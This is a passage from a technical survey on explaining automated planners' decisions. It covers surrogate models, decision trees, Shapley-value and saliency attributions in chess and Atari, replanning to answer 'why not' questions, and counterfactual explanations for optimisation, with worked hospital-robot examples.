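In the shortest-path test, a single number shifted the costs of the roads in a network, and CLEMO became far more coherent with almost no loss of accuracy. The knapsack study was larger, with 40 problems of 25 items each. The solver chose how much of each item to pack, including fractions of an item, based on its value and weight. Across the four types of problem, CLEMO cut cost incoherence by roughly 60% and constraint incoherence by more than 99%. Its accuracy loss was 10 to 12% higher than the baseline's, less than the "roughly 20%" that Otto and colleagues report in their text.

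CLEMO did much less well on vehicle routing. Four vehicles had to serve 16 customers, and a heuristic solver from Google had five seconds to find good routes. CLEMO reduced cost incoherence by about 5% and constraint incoherence by about 3%. Otto and colleagues also describe this explanation as "significantly more coherent", which seems too strong for such small reductions. This test was the most like everyday planning, and the only one in which the solver could not guarantee an optimal solution. A dispatcher could probably have guessed the resulting explanation, which was that total cost depended mainly on the distances between the depot and the farthest customers.

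CLEMO did not make explanations more stable either. Otto and colleagues refitted the knapsack surrogates on ten fresh sets of samples and scored how much the most important features agreed, from 0 to 5. CLEMO averaged between 2.3 and 3.4 depending on the type of problem, about the same as the baseline. Someone who requested the same explanation twice could therefore see different important features, even though the task and solver had not changed.

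### Rules for a whole policy

When the outcomes of actions are uncertain, a planner needs a policy that gives an action for every situation it might reach, not just a fixed list of actions. A surrogate can then approximate the whole policy instead of one decision.

*Identification of Unexpected Decisions in Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2020) uses a rule to approximate a form of MCTS for planners that cannot observe the true state. The planner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation. In the paper's method, XPOMCP, an expert first writes a rule with blanks, such as "go fast when the probability of a clear path is at least x". A logic solver then fills in the blanks so that the rule agrees with as many decisions as possible in recorded runs of the planner.

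One test of XPOMCP used a standard puzzle in which a tiger waits behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The planner can open a door or take a small penalty to listen, but 15% of the time it hears the tiger on the wrong side. On one set of runs, XPOMCP found that the planner listened while its confidence in either side was at most 84.7%, and opened a door at 96.6% or more. These thresholds are far apart because the planner's confidence jumps from 85% after hearing the tiger once on one side to 97% after hearing it there twice. In effect, the planner waits until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other.

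The other test involved a robot that had to choose its speed along a path whose segments might be clear, lightly obstructed or heavily obstructed. The fitted rule was that it went fast when at least one of these held:

- the probability of a clear segment was at least 0.910
- the probability of a heavily obstructed one was at most 0.013
- the probability of a clear segment was at least 0.838 and that of a lightly obstructed one at least 0.132

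This rule did not match 33 of 3,500 decisions. Most of those were near the rule's boundary, but XPOMCP flagged four that were far from it. In one of the four, the robot had gone fast while assigning almost equal probabilities to the three conditions.

Mazzi and colleagues had deliberately caused the exceptions to the rule by setting the wrong value for a parameter that controls how widely the search explores. The exceptions were therefore at least as useful as the rule. In the tiger puzzle, where they could compute the correct policy and count the planner's real mistakes, XPOMCP found nearly all of the mistakes with few false alarms. A standard anomaly detector, which had no expert's rule to use, did much worse.

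The method depends on the expert knowing what sort of rule to write. The speed rule also considers only the current segment, so a decision that made sense because of the path ahead could look like a mistake. In *Learning Symbolic Persistent Macro-Actions for POMDP Solving Over Time* (2025), the expert only defines the facts that rules may mention, and a program looks for the shortest rules that fit the recorded runs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) applies the same technique to learned policies, so for this kind of surrogate it matters little whether the decisions came from search or training.

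### Decision trees

A decision tree, another common surrogate for a policy, is a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state that ends in an action. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) describes one way to build a tree from an existing policy. A program records what the policy does, fits a tree to the record, and lets the tree act. It then adds to the record the states the tree reached and the actions the original policy would have taken there, and fits the tree again. Without this second round, a small mistake could take the tree into states that its training never covered.

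Copying every decision tends to produce a very large tree. *dtControl 2+ε* (Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues, 2026) makes trees smaller by allowing them to perform slightly worse than the optimal policy. The tool builds a tree from an optimal policy, then uses a model checker, a program that calculates exactly how well a policy performs, to confirm that the loss is at most a chosen amount, ε.

In their example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site without hitting obstacles, and each move has a 10% chance of sliding it south instead. A tree that copies the optimal policy exactly has 33 nodes. Leaving out decisions that never arise or make no difference reduces it to 21 nodes and keeps performance optimal. If the robot's chance of success is allowed to fall by 0.001, five nodes are enough, and the robot goes up to the top edge, then right to the far edge, then down. With ε at 0.01,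 30 of their 38 benchmark tasks needed no more than 15 nodes, and 18 needed just one.

The single-node trees are also informative, because they can show that the planner's choices made little difference. For one task, about processes competing for a shared resource, an exact tree had 171,373 nodes, but nearly all the choices in it were equally good. If a user asks why the planner made one of them, the correct answer is that it didn't matter, but LIME would still have produced a list of weights.

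These small trees may not explain the original policy. The model checker guarantees that the tree performs about as well as that policy, but the tree may choose different actions. For example, the five-node tree sends the hillside robot up where moving right would be slightly safer, so it cannot explain why the optimal policy moves right. This is not a problem if the operator runs the tree instead of the original policy, because the tree is then the policy being explained. Kinská and colleagues also have to solve the whole task before they build a tree. Most of their benchmarks had between 40,000 and 500,000 states, but people use search mainly on tasks far too large to solve completely.

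### Where the approximation breaks down

The robot's sudden switch is typical of planning problems. In *Decision-Tree Surrogates for Weak Counterfactual Explanations in Integer Optimization*, Goerigk, Kurtz and Merten (2026) study problems whose variables are whole numbers, such as how many depots to open. They prove that the tasks for which a given kind of solution is optimal form a set of flat-sided regions. A tiny change to a task can move it across a side and change which solution is optimal.

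A decision tree suits this shape better than a line. On the hospital map, the single question "is c above 5?" reproduces the robot's route exactly. Goerigk and colleagues build trees whose questions follow the sides of the regions, and use them to search for small changes that would make a desired solution optimal. In the knapsack study by Otto and colleagues, however, ordinary decision trees were more accurate than separately fitted lines but violated the constraints about four times as badly.

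Some altered tasks have no solution. CLEMO discards these samples and draws new ones because there is no plan to fit, so its explanations leave out the changes that would make the task impossible. If closing one more corridor would cut the ward off, the nurse needs to know that more than the effect of a slightly higher cost.

It is also unclear which altered tasks to sample. A learned model's training data gives some idea of which inputs are normal, but a planner needs no training data. By default, Otto and colleagues draw each number from a bell curve around its present value, with a spread of a fifth of that value. If that spread is the standard deviation, c would exceed 5 on the hospital map less than once in 2,000 samples. With the 1,000 samples they use, the explanation would more often than not leave out route B. Drawing each number separately also misses changes that happen together,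 such as when mopping slows several corridors at noon.

In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2021) give a good answer to the sampling problem for policies. They simulate the policy from the current state and build a tree of the actions it is likely to take next, with the probability of each branch, so every sample is a situation that could arise. They point out that the tree from an MCTS search can't serve this purpose because it records what the search tried rather than what the planner will do. Their method works for any policy, but if the planner runs a new search at every step, each simulated step needs its own search.

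The time these runs take may be the most practical obstacle. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a classifier 5,000 times on a laptop and got an explanation in under three seconds, though a large image network took about ten minutes. For the vehicle routes, 1,000 samples at five seconds each take about 83 minutes on one machine. A planner that needed ten minutes per task would take about a week for the same number of samples. If the nurse only wants to know what the robot would do with the A–W corridor at a cost of 6, running the planner once on that task gives her the exact answer.

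## Scoring how much each part of the input matters

LIME's weights are a kind of feature attribution. Another way to score the parts of an input is to remove them and run the system again, which requires no surrogate. This seems to suit planners, since deleting a corridor from a map is as easy as greying out a patch of an image. But a planning task with parts missing may have no solution, which leaves no plan to compare with the original.

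### Perturbation saliency and Shapley values

The simplest method, perturbation saliency, removes or blurs one part of the input, leaves the rest alone, and scores the part by how much the output changes:

S(i) = |f(x) − f(x without i)|

For images, people usually show the scores as a heat map, called a saliency map. On the hospital map, closing the corridor from A to W raises the cost of a delivery from 5 to 7, so that corridor scores 2. Closing the corridor from B to W doesn't change the cost, so that corridor scores 0.

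The method goes wrong when one part can replace another. If both routes had a cost of 5, closing either corridor alone would change nothing and both would score 0, even though the robot needs one of them.

The Shapley value deals with this by removing parts in combination as well. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. Let F be a set of n players, and let v(C) be the payoff that a smaller group C would get on its own. Player i's share is

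φᵢ = Σ [|C|!·(n − |C| − 1)! / n!]·(v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C))

where the sum runs over every group C that leaves i out. In other words, the players join one at a time in a random order, and φᵢ is the average amount by which the payoff rises when i joins.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties have a majority and no party has one alone, so a party gives a coalition its majority only when it joins second. Each party is second in a third of the possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, including the one with 2 seats.

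Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions: the shares add up to the whole gain, players who always contribute equally get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and when two games are added together, each player's shares are added too.

To explain a prediction, one treats the features as players and lets v(C) be the prediction when only the features in C are known. But a learned model needs a value for every feature, so, as Beechey and colleagues point out, one has to assume something about the missing ones. The usual solution is to average over the values those features take in the data. A planner has no such data, and removing a fact from its task creates a different task.

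### Removing pieces from a chessboard

Chess teachers have long told students to imagine a position without a certain piece. Spinnato (2025), in *Towards Piece-by-Piece Explanations for Chess Positions with SHAP*, turns this exercise into a Shapley calculation, using a standard program for estimating Shapley values. The players are the pieces on the board, and the payoff comes from Stockfish 17.1, an engine that combines search with a neural evaluation of positions. Stockfish gives each position a score s in hundredths of a pawn, which Spinnato converts into a probability that White will win:

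p = 1/(1 + exp(−0.00368·s))

A level position converts to 0.5, a one-pawn lead to 0.59, and a three-pawn lead to 0.75. The conversion is necessary because engines often represent a forced checkmate as an arbitrarily large number, which would dominate any average.

Both kings stay on the board. A position with only the kings is a draw, so the baseline is 0.5 and the scores of the other pieces add up to p − 0.5. Spinnato's program tries up to 10,000 boards per position and gives Stockfish a tenth of a second for each. He puts the practical limit at about 14 pieces, which take around five minutes on a laptop. Fourteen pieces can be present or absent in 16,384 combinations, while the 30 pieces besides the kings on a full board have more than a billion.

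Some of these boards are illegal, for example because Black is in checkmate but it is White's turn. The program then switches the side to move, and if the board is still illegal, it assigns a value of 0.5. Both repairs can distort the scores. An extra move can decide a chess game, so switching the turn may change the evaluation for reasons unrelated to the missing piece, and the 0.5 does not come from Stockfish. Because p always lies between 0 and 1, the assigned value is off by at most 0.5.

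The results often agree with a good player's judgment. In one position each side has a rook, but pawns hem in Black's. The white rook contributes 0.56 towards White's chances and the black rook only 0.32 towards Black's, although beginners learn to value all rooks equally.

Another position is harder to interpret. Black is winning easily, and the white pawn on f4 has a score that favours Black because it blocks a checkmate by White on several of the boards with pieces removed. White may never get that chance in the actual game. Spinnato warns that a score is an average over many boards and differs from the effect of removing the piece from the current one. Many of those boards could never arise from the current position, so a high or low score is no reason to move a piece.

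The method also can't score a king, because engines don't evaluate boards without one. Spinnato shows a position from a 2015 tournament in which the best move was a quiet king move, which none of the scores could indicate. He recommends the scores as a teaching aid but has not tested them on learners.

### Scoring pieces for a particular move

Spinnato's scores explain how Stockfish rates a position, but a puzzled player is more likely to ask about a move. Beechey and colleagues distinguish between an agent's behaviour, the outcomes of that behaviour and the agent's predictions of those outcomes. They argue that earlier work produced misleading explanations by confusing the three.

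An older method, SARFA, explains individual moves. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019) designed it in *Explain Your Move* because two existing kinds of saliency map highlighted the wrong pieces. In their opening example, Stockfish moves a bishop and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in this, but both kinds of map highlight it because removing a queen changes the value of nearly every move.

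SARFA removes one piece at a time and combines two measurements. Let Q(s,a) be the engine's value for move a in position s, let â be the move it chose, and let s′ be the position without the piece. The first measurement, specificity, is how much the chosen move loses relative to all the others:

P(s,â) = exp(Q(s,â)) / Σₐ exp(Q(s,a))

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

The second, relevance, is lower when removing the piece also changes how the other moves compare with one another:

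K = 1/(1 + D)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it compares the other moves' relative values before and after the removal. The saliency of the piece is the harmonic mean of the two measurements:

S = 2KΔp/(K + Δp)

Suppose the chosen move has a value of 2 and the only two other moves have values of 1 and 0.

| Effect of removing the piece | Δp | K | Saliency |
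|---|---|---|---|
| All three values fall by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The chosen move falls from 2 to 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.62 |
| The worst move rises from 0 to 2 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

The first row resembles the white queen, and SARFA correctly ignores it. The piece in the last row affects only a different move. K is supposed to discount such a piece, but it lowers the saliency only from 0.39 to 0.36. A harmonic mean depends mostly on the smaller of its two inputs, so K has little effect unless it is about as small as Δp.

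Puri and colleagues showed 15 chess puzzles to 40 players rated between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no saliency map or with a map from SARFA, Greydanus and colleagues' method, or Iyer and colleagues' method. The Greydanus method is based on changes in the position's value and in the preferences among all moves, while the Iyer method is based only on the change in the chosen move's value.

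| | No map | SARFA | Greydanus method | Iyer method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved | 56.67% | 72.41% | 40.84% | 24.60% |
| Average time (seconds) | 77.53 | 67.02 | 70.95 | 102.26 |

SARFA's maps raised accuracy by about 16 percentage points, while players shown the other maps did much worse than players shown none. The paper's text contradicts this table by describing the Iyer maps as "marginally better than showing no saliency maps". In the table, players who saw the Iyer maps solved fewer than half as many puzzles as players with no map, and took 25 seconds longer. The text, the table or both must be wrong, which makes the rest of the results harder to trust.

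Even if the table is right, the maps may have worked as hints. Puri and colleagues computed them for the winning move, so a good map highlighted the pieces in the solution, and a player could use it to find the move without learning why Stockfish preferred it. In their other main test, three experts marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA agreed with them more closely than the older methods did. So its maps look right to strong players, but the engine's search may have depended on other pieces.

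### Testing what a saliency map seems to show

People can easily make up a story about what a system is doing from a saliency map. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers had based on such maps, and only three came with further experimental evidence. They then tested three claims of their own on neural networks trained to play Atari games, using both of the methods that SARFA was compared with and a third. These networks choose actions without searching, but the maps come from the same kind of calculation.

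Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known claim about Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball to knock bricks out of a wall. The claim is that trained agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the wall, and saliency maps seemed to support it because they highlighted the tunnel. If the claim were true, the highlighting should have followed the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways, but it faded when the tunnel moved left and grew stronger when the tunnel moved right.

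In Amidar, a maze game, the maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's own character. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. Each change made the agent play worse, by a different amount, but the maps hardly changed. They also measured almost no relationship between how close enemies were and how salient they were, although the maps had given the impression that enemies became more salient as they approached.

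Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which people then need to test by changing the game itself. They did not test SARFA. The work on SARFA also involved changing the board, but not to test such hypotheses.

Later evidence from users is also discouraging. *GANterfactual-RL* (2023) reports that when Huber and colleagues showed people important moments from agents' play, adding saliency maps did not improve their understanding of the agents' strategies. In the paper's own study, people understood strategies better after seeing altered images that would have changed the agent's action, but they were dissatisfied with these explanations. The paper suggests that people find saliency maps more satisfying. If so, user satisfaction is a poor way to choose between the two methods.

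### When removing parts leaves no plan

Chess engines can evaluate most boards with pieces missing, but many planning tasks stop making sense after far fewer removals. For example, a Shapley calculation on the hospital map could treat the corridors A–W and B–W as the two players and the lowest delivery cost as the result.

| Corridors open | Lowest cost |
|---|---|
| A–W and B–W | 5 |
| A–W only | 5 |
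| B–W only | 7 |
| Neither | No plan |

The Shapley formula needs a number in the last row, so someone has to invent a penalty cost, M. If A–W joins first, it lowers the cost from M to 5, and if it joins second, it lowers the cost from 7 to 5. B–W lowers the cost from M to 7 if it joins first and has no effect if it joins second. Averaging over the two orders gives

φ(A–W) = ½·[(M − 5) + (7 − 5)] = (M − 3)/2

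φ(B–W) = ½·[(M − 7) + 0] = (M − 7)/2

| M | Credit to A–W | Credit to B–W | B–W's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 30% |
| 20 | 8.5 | 6.5 | 43% |
| 100 | 48.5 | 46.5 | 49% |

B–W can receive almost half the credit, even though the robot doesn't use it and closing it wouldn't change the delivery. The credit is justified in one sense, because the robot could still reach the ward through B if A–W were closed. But that explains why the ward is reachable, and the nurse asked why the robot went through A. Only the difference between the two credits is relevant to her question, and it is 2 whatever the value of M, which is just the difference between the routes' costs.

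Larger tasks make this worse. If the only route to a ward consists of ten corridors, 1,023 of the 1,024 combinations of open and closed corridors have no plan, so nearly all the numbers in the calculation are M. Perturbation saliency uses M less often because it closes only one corridor at a time, but it still requires M for any corridor the robot must use.

One could instead score the choice of route, with a payoff of 1 if the robot goes through A and 0 if it takes another route. If having no plan also counts as 0, A–W gets a credit of 1 and B–W gets 0. This looks more sensible, but the credits still depend on the value invented for having no plan. If that value is 0.5, they become 0.75 and −0.25.

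The credit of 0 for B–W also leaves out a fact the nurse might want to know, that the robot would switch to B if the cost of B–W fell from 4 to below 2. Removing a corridor can only raise a route's cost or make the route impossible, so no combination of removals can show that lowering a corridor's cost would change the robot's choice.

### Changing values instead of removing them

Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, mostly avoid the missing-plan problem by changing variables instead of deleting them. They study planners that choose actions to earn rewards when outcomes are uncertain. In their method, MeanRESP, a variable is a cause of an action if a different value would have changed the action. If changing that variable alone is never enough, MeanRESP also changes other variables, but only in ways that would not have changed the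 action by themselves. The more of these extra changes a cause needs, the lower its responsibility score. The score also reflects how many of the cause's alternative values would change the action.

Suppose the cost of either corridor can be any whole number from 1 to 10, and the robot stays with A if the routes tie. With B–W at its usual cost, the robot switches to B when A–W costs 6 or more, which is 5 of the 10 possible values, so A–W has a responsibility of 0.5. With A–W at its usual cost, the robot switches only when B–W costs 1, so B–W has a responsibility of 0.1.

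A plan exists for every one of these costs, and MeanRESP checks only whether the action changes, so there is no need to assign a value to failure. B–W's small score is also justified, because the robot would use B–W if its cost were low enough.

However, somebody still has to choose the range. If costs can go up to 20, A–W's responsibility rises to 0.75 and B–W's falls to 0.05. If they can only lie between 2 and 5, neither corridor is a cause by itself. An example by Nashed and colleagues has the same weakness. A robot can reach four goals with different rewards, limited to between −100 and 100. One reward is already 100, and MeanRESP does not count it as a cause because no permitted value would change the action. With a higher limit, it might have counted as one. A hospital can at least look up how much its corridor costs vary, but there is no record of what an impossible delivery would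 cost.

Nashed and colleagues show that the sampled version of MeanRESP estimates something like a Shapley value, reduced according to how many other variables had to change. In four small test tasks, the two approaches differed on roughly 10 to 20% of the most important variables.

More importantly, MeanRESP can assign responsibility to rewards, outcome probabilities and future states, as well as to facts about the present. In one version of the robot example, repairs earned a small reward, so the robot planned to keep getting repaired and would never visit two of the goals. Only one goal's reward had any responsibility for its action. Nashed and colleagues point out that this could alert a designer to a badly specified objective. A score for the robot's location or condition would have been much less likely to reveal the problem.

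They also asked about 200 people to watch three clips of a simulated self-driving car and rank seven explanations of what it did. Explanations from MeanRESP ranked above those from older methods that used the same kind of information. One of the older methods was close to perturbation saliency, since it changed facts about the current state and measured the effect on the state's value. None used Shapley values. The study recorded which explanations people preferred but did not test whether people could predict what the car would do next.

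People most liked explanations that cited facts about the present or facts about future states, with no clear difference between the two. For a planner, explanations about future states probably deserve more attention. In one chess position that Puri and colleagues use to illustrate SARFA, White gives up the queen for a pawn. Black's king has to capture the queen, and White's rook then gives checkmate while a bishop guards the king's escape square. The saliency map highlights the queen, the rook and the bishop, which is a useful clue, but it doesn't show the moves that justify the sacrifice. Puri and colleagues have to describe those in words.

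The nurse's question has the same difficulty on a smaller scale. The robot goes through A because the route through B would cost 7. That 7 is the sum of two corridor costs along a route the robot never takes. Because the sum is not one of the planner's inputs, a method that scores inputs cannot show it, and someone has to plan the route through B to find it.

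## Answering "why not?" by planning again

To find the cost of the route through B, someone adds the nurse's foil to the task as a requirement, runs the planner once more, and compares the two plans. When the robot has to drive to B first, the planner returns a delivery with a cost of 7 instead of 5, so the answer to "why not through B?" is that it would add 2 to the cost. That answer is exact, and it doesn't require choosing a sampling range or assigning a cost to failure.

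Forcing a planner's first move produces a whole plan, with a cost and consequences that the user can inspect. Classifiers have no close equivalent, because forcing the husky classifier to output "wolf" would produce only that label.

### Undoing the user's action

A question about the middle of a plan takes more work. Fox and colleagues propose following the original plan up to the point where the user would have acted differently, inserting the user's action there, and planning again from the resulting state. The planner may then undo the action. Suppose driving from B to W cost 10 instead of 4, and the robot could drive back from B to D for 3. Going back and taking the usual route to the ward would cost 3 + 5 = 8, which is less than 10, so the planner would send the robot back. The nurse, who asked about the route through B, would get the route through A with a detour to B at the start.

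There are four possible outcomes:

- The planner undoes the user's action and resumes the original plan.
- The new plan differs for a few steps and then rejoins the original. The remaining steps are identical, so only the costs of the differing stretches matter.
- The new plan reaches the goal without rejoining the original.
- The planner finds no plan.

Forbidding a return to the state where the user's action began rules out the first outcome. On the altered map, the robot would have to continue from B, and the nurse would learn that her route costs 13 against 5. If the map had a longer way round, the planner could still use it to get back to the original plan. The wording of the third outcome follows *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018). Fox and colleagues call this outcome a plan for a different goal, which would hardly answer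 the user's question.

Borgo and colleagues also show that the answer depends on where planning restarts. In their example, two drivers have two trucks and must take two packages to different places. The planner uses both trucks, but the user wants to keep one in reserve, so she suggests loading both packages into the first. The program can represent her suggestion only as a single action, loading the second package into that truck.

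If the planner starts again from the beginning and must include that action, it swaps the packages and still uses both trucks. If it starts from the moment after the loading, one truck delivers both packages. But in a version where one driver starts far away, the plan still includes his walk to the depot, though he is no longer needed, and the deliveries take 186 units of time. Planning the parts before and after the loading separately removes the walk and cuts the total to 104. However, once the planner has changed the early part of the plan, the situation the user had in mind may never arise.

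Users can also propose something impossible. In *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, Brandão, Canal and colleagues tested a case in which the user drew an alternative path for a robot arm that made the robot hit an object behind it. Their program looked for the nearest collision-free path, asked whether the user meant that one, and reported that it still had a higher path cost than the planner's original path.

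### Turning a question into a constraint

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, worked out how planning again can answer most of the questions people ask about plans. They showed 15 people plans from three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 157 began with "why". They sorted the questions by the constraint each implied.

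| Question about actions X and Y | Times asked | Constraint on the new plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why is X in the plan? | 75 | Leave X out |
| Why X at this point, rather than Y? | 35 | Do Y at this point |
| Why is X not in the plan? | 17 | Include X |
| Why is X before Y, or after it? | 10 | Reverse the order |
| Why is X outside this period? | 6 | Allow X only within the period |
| Why is X at this time? | 6 | Move X earlier or later by a set amount |
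| Why is X not done in this period? | 2 | Include X within the period |
| Other questions | 17 | None |

Krarup and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the questions were contrastive. This figure depends on their reading the largest group of questions, "why is X in the plan?", as "why is X in the plan rather than not?" Some of the people who asked these questions may have had a more specific alternative to X in mind.

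The next step is to write the constraint into the domain model, so that an ordinary planner can handle it without changes to its code. To force an action X into the plan, one adds a new fact, "X has happened", makes it an effect of X, and adds it to the goal. To keep X out, one makes the fact "X has not happened" true at the start, has X delete it, and adds it to the goal. To limit when X can happen, one gives it an extra precondition that holds only during the permitted period. Each change only restricts the task, so every plan for the new task should also be a plan for the old one. *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019) still uses a separate program to check each new plan against the original domain model. Users in safety-critical work have reason to distrust an answer that comes from an altered model.

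The planner can satisfy these constraints without doing what the user meant. In a warehouse example from both papers, a robot called Tom stands beside a pallet that needs moving, then drives away and leaves it for a robot called Jerry. A user asks why Tom doesn't pick it up. In the version by Cashmore and colleagues, the planner makes Tom pick up the pallet and put it straight back down. The new plan takes 23.5 units of time instead of 20, and the extra 3.5 is the time it takes to load and unload a pallet.

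Krarup and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the forced action to contribute to a goal. Their method makes a marked copy of every fact that the action produces. Any later action that relies on a marked fact also produces marked facts, and at least one goal has to end up marked. They tested it by asking why Tom had not set up shelf 4, which the plan did not need. Without the marking, the new plan took 23 units, and Tom set up the shelf but nothing else used it. With the marking, the plan took 29 units, because Tom also put a pallet down on the shelf and picked it up again. Setting up the shelf was now part of a chain of actions leading to a goal, but the plan would still work if all three actions were deleted.

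Planning again is usually quick enough for a conversation. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random constraints for 12 standard tasks and found that the median increase in planning time was below 4 seconds for every task. The planner failed to find a plan within the time limit, usually three minutes, for 86 of the constraints. When they added constraints to a task one after another, the planner could still find a plan within five minutes for 20 of 30 tasks with twelve constraints in place.

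In their second study, 20 people questioned the warehouse plan, and all saw the new plan beside the old one. For half, the program also highlighted the differences and the costs. This group's median satisfaction rating was 4 out of 5, against 3 for the others. The result supports highlighting, but everyone received a new plan, so the study can't show whether replanning helps. It also measured satisfaction rather than how well people understood the plan.

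Some participants wanted more than a second plan. One expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else". At the end of the warehouse plan, for example, Tom drives to an empty shelf for no obvious reason. Forbidding that move lengthens the plan from 20 units to 23.5, because only one robot fits at each shelf and without it Tom would block the shelf where Jerry has to deliver. Comparing the plans shows that the move is worth making, but the user has to work out why from two lists of actions.

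Sarwar applies the same method to hybrid systems, where quantities such as speed or fuel change continuously between actions. The questions he covers include why an action occurs so many times and whether the plan could be shorter or quicker. Asking whether a plan could be quicker doesn't single out an action, so the program limits the duration and plans again, adjusting the limit until it has found the best plan it can. Failure is also harder to interpret, because no algorithm can decide in every case whether a hybrid task has a plan. A planner that returns nothing may have failed on a solvable task, so Sarwar adds a check that tries to prove that no plan exists within set bounds.

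### When the planner is not optimal

Comparing 7 with 5 justifies the robot's route because the planner found the lowest-cost plan in both runs. Many planners don't guarantee this, so the forced plan can be better than the original. With the overestimating heuristic described earlier, A* sends the robot through B at a cost of 7. If the nurse asks "why not through A?" and someone forces that route, the planner returns a plan with a cost of 5, which is better than the one she was given.

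This happened often in the tests by Krarup and colleagues, even though they generated the constraints at random. In one task, replacing a single action shortened the plan from about 256 time units to about 171. They count this as a benefit, since an expert who suspects a plan is weak can find a better one by asking about it. But the procedure has failed as an explanation. The true answer to the user's question is that the planner "did not find B", which Brandão and colleagues include in their list of explanations.

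The opposite error is harder to notice. If the planner finds a poor plan for the foil, the original looks justified when it isn't. For example, if the original plan costs 5 and the best plan containing the user's action costs 4, but the planner only finds one costing 9, the user will compare 5 with 9 and give up a good idea. Ruling this out requires a lower bound on the cost of every plan that contains the foil, which a planner that stops at the first decent plan doesn't provide. Running out of time is a similar problem, because the user can't tell whether her suggestion was impossible or just needed more planning time.

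### What would make the foil best

Forcing a foil shows what would have happened otherwise, so *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (Marfil, Bustos and Bandera, 2026) classes the method of Krarup and colleagues as counterfactual reasoning. Counterfactual explanations of learned models instead start from the foil and look for a change that would make the system choose it. For the robot, that change is raising the cost of A–W above 5 or lowering the cost of B–W below 2.

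With a learned model, people usually find such changes by searching through altered inputs. With a planner, one can often calculate them by inverse optimisation. Ordinary optimisation takes the costs c as given and looks for the plan x with the lowest total, c·x, where x records which corridors the robot uses. Inverse optimisation takes a desired plan x* as given and looks for new costs c′, as close as possible to c, that satisfy

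c′·x* ≤ c′·x for every plan x

On the hospital map, the new costs have to eliminate a difference of 2 between the routes. We could raise D–A or A–W by 2, or lower D–B or B–W by 2. If "close" means the smallest total change, all four options are equally good, and so is any combination of them that adds up to 2. If it means the smallest straight-line distance, the best answer is to change all four costs by 0.5. We can't determine mathematically which of these the nurse would find useful.

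Korikov, Shleyfman and Beck introduced counterfactual explanations for optimisation in 2021. According to *Counterfactual Explanations for Linear Optimization* (Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog, 2024), their method allowed changes only to the objective being minimised, and the user could ask for a change in only one variable. Unlike in standard inverse optimisation, the user specifies a property, such as "the robot goes through B", and leaves the rest of the plan open. Kurtz and colleagues also let the constraints change and define three kinds of counterfactual.

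- In a weak counterfactual, at least one optimal solution has the desired property. Raising A–W to exactly 5 is enough, although the routes then tie and the robot may still go through A.
- In a strong counterfactual, every optimal solution has the property, so A–W has to rise above 5.
- In a relative counterfactual, a solution with the property only has to meet a cost target. If the hospital accepts any delivery that costs at most 6, B–W only has to fall to 3.

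Weak and strong counterfactuals appear intractable to compute in general, while computing relative ones takes about as long as solving the original problem. *Counterfactual Explanations for Integer Optimization Problems* (2025) extends weak and strong counterfactuals to problems with whole-number variables, where both costs and constraints may change.

These calculations all identify which solution would be best, but a planner that isn't optimal may not return it. The robot with the faulty heuristic already goes through B, even though A–W still costs 3.

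### Whether the change is possible

The usual example for learned models is a rejected loan. The applicant is told that she would have got the loan if her salary were €1,500 higher and she had €900 more in her account. She may be unable to raise her salary, and the smallest change that alters a classifier's output can be one that no real applicant could make.

Kurtz and colleagues deal with this by having each affected person state which inputs she can change, and by how much. Their main example is the optimiser that the World Food Programme uses to choose food for its aid baskets. A supplier whose product is left out can ask how far her price would have to fall for the optimiser to include it. If she can reformulate the product, she can also ask what change in its nutrients would be enough. She can act on the answers because she controls these inputs.

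The hospital's corridor costs are different. Nobody wants A–W to become slower, and if B–W costs 4 because of its length, no one can reduce it to 2. The nurse can still see from the numbers how close the decision was, but she can't usefully act on them. She could make the robot go through B by entering a false cost in the domain model, but the planner would then use that false cost for every later delivery.

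Planners have one advantage here because each number in a domain model stands for something in the world. They lose this advantage when a learned model supplies the numbers, for example by estimating travel costs from a picture of the terrain. *CF-OPT* (2024) reports that a simple search for counterfactuals in such a system produces adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, meaningless changes that happen to alter the output.

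When a task has no plan, there is no foil to compare, so the useful question is what change would make a plan possible. Göbelbecker and colleagues (2010) called such a change to the starting state an excuse. It might, for instance, add an object. If both corridors into the ward were closed, "A–W is open" would be an excuse. So would "the parcel is already on the ward", so one also needs a rule to exclude excuses that assume the goal. An excuse is usually something the robot can't bring about itself, because if the robot could have opened the corridor, the planner would have included that in the plan. Kurtz and colleagues mention a similar idea in linear optimisation, where several researchers have studied the smallest change to the data that makes an impossible problem solvable.

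### Goals that cannot all be met

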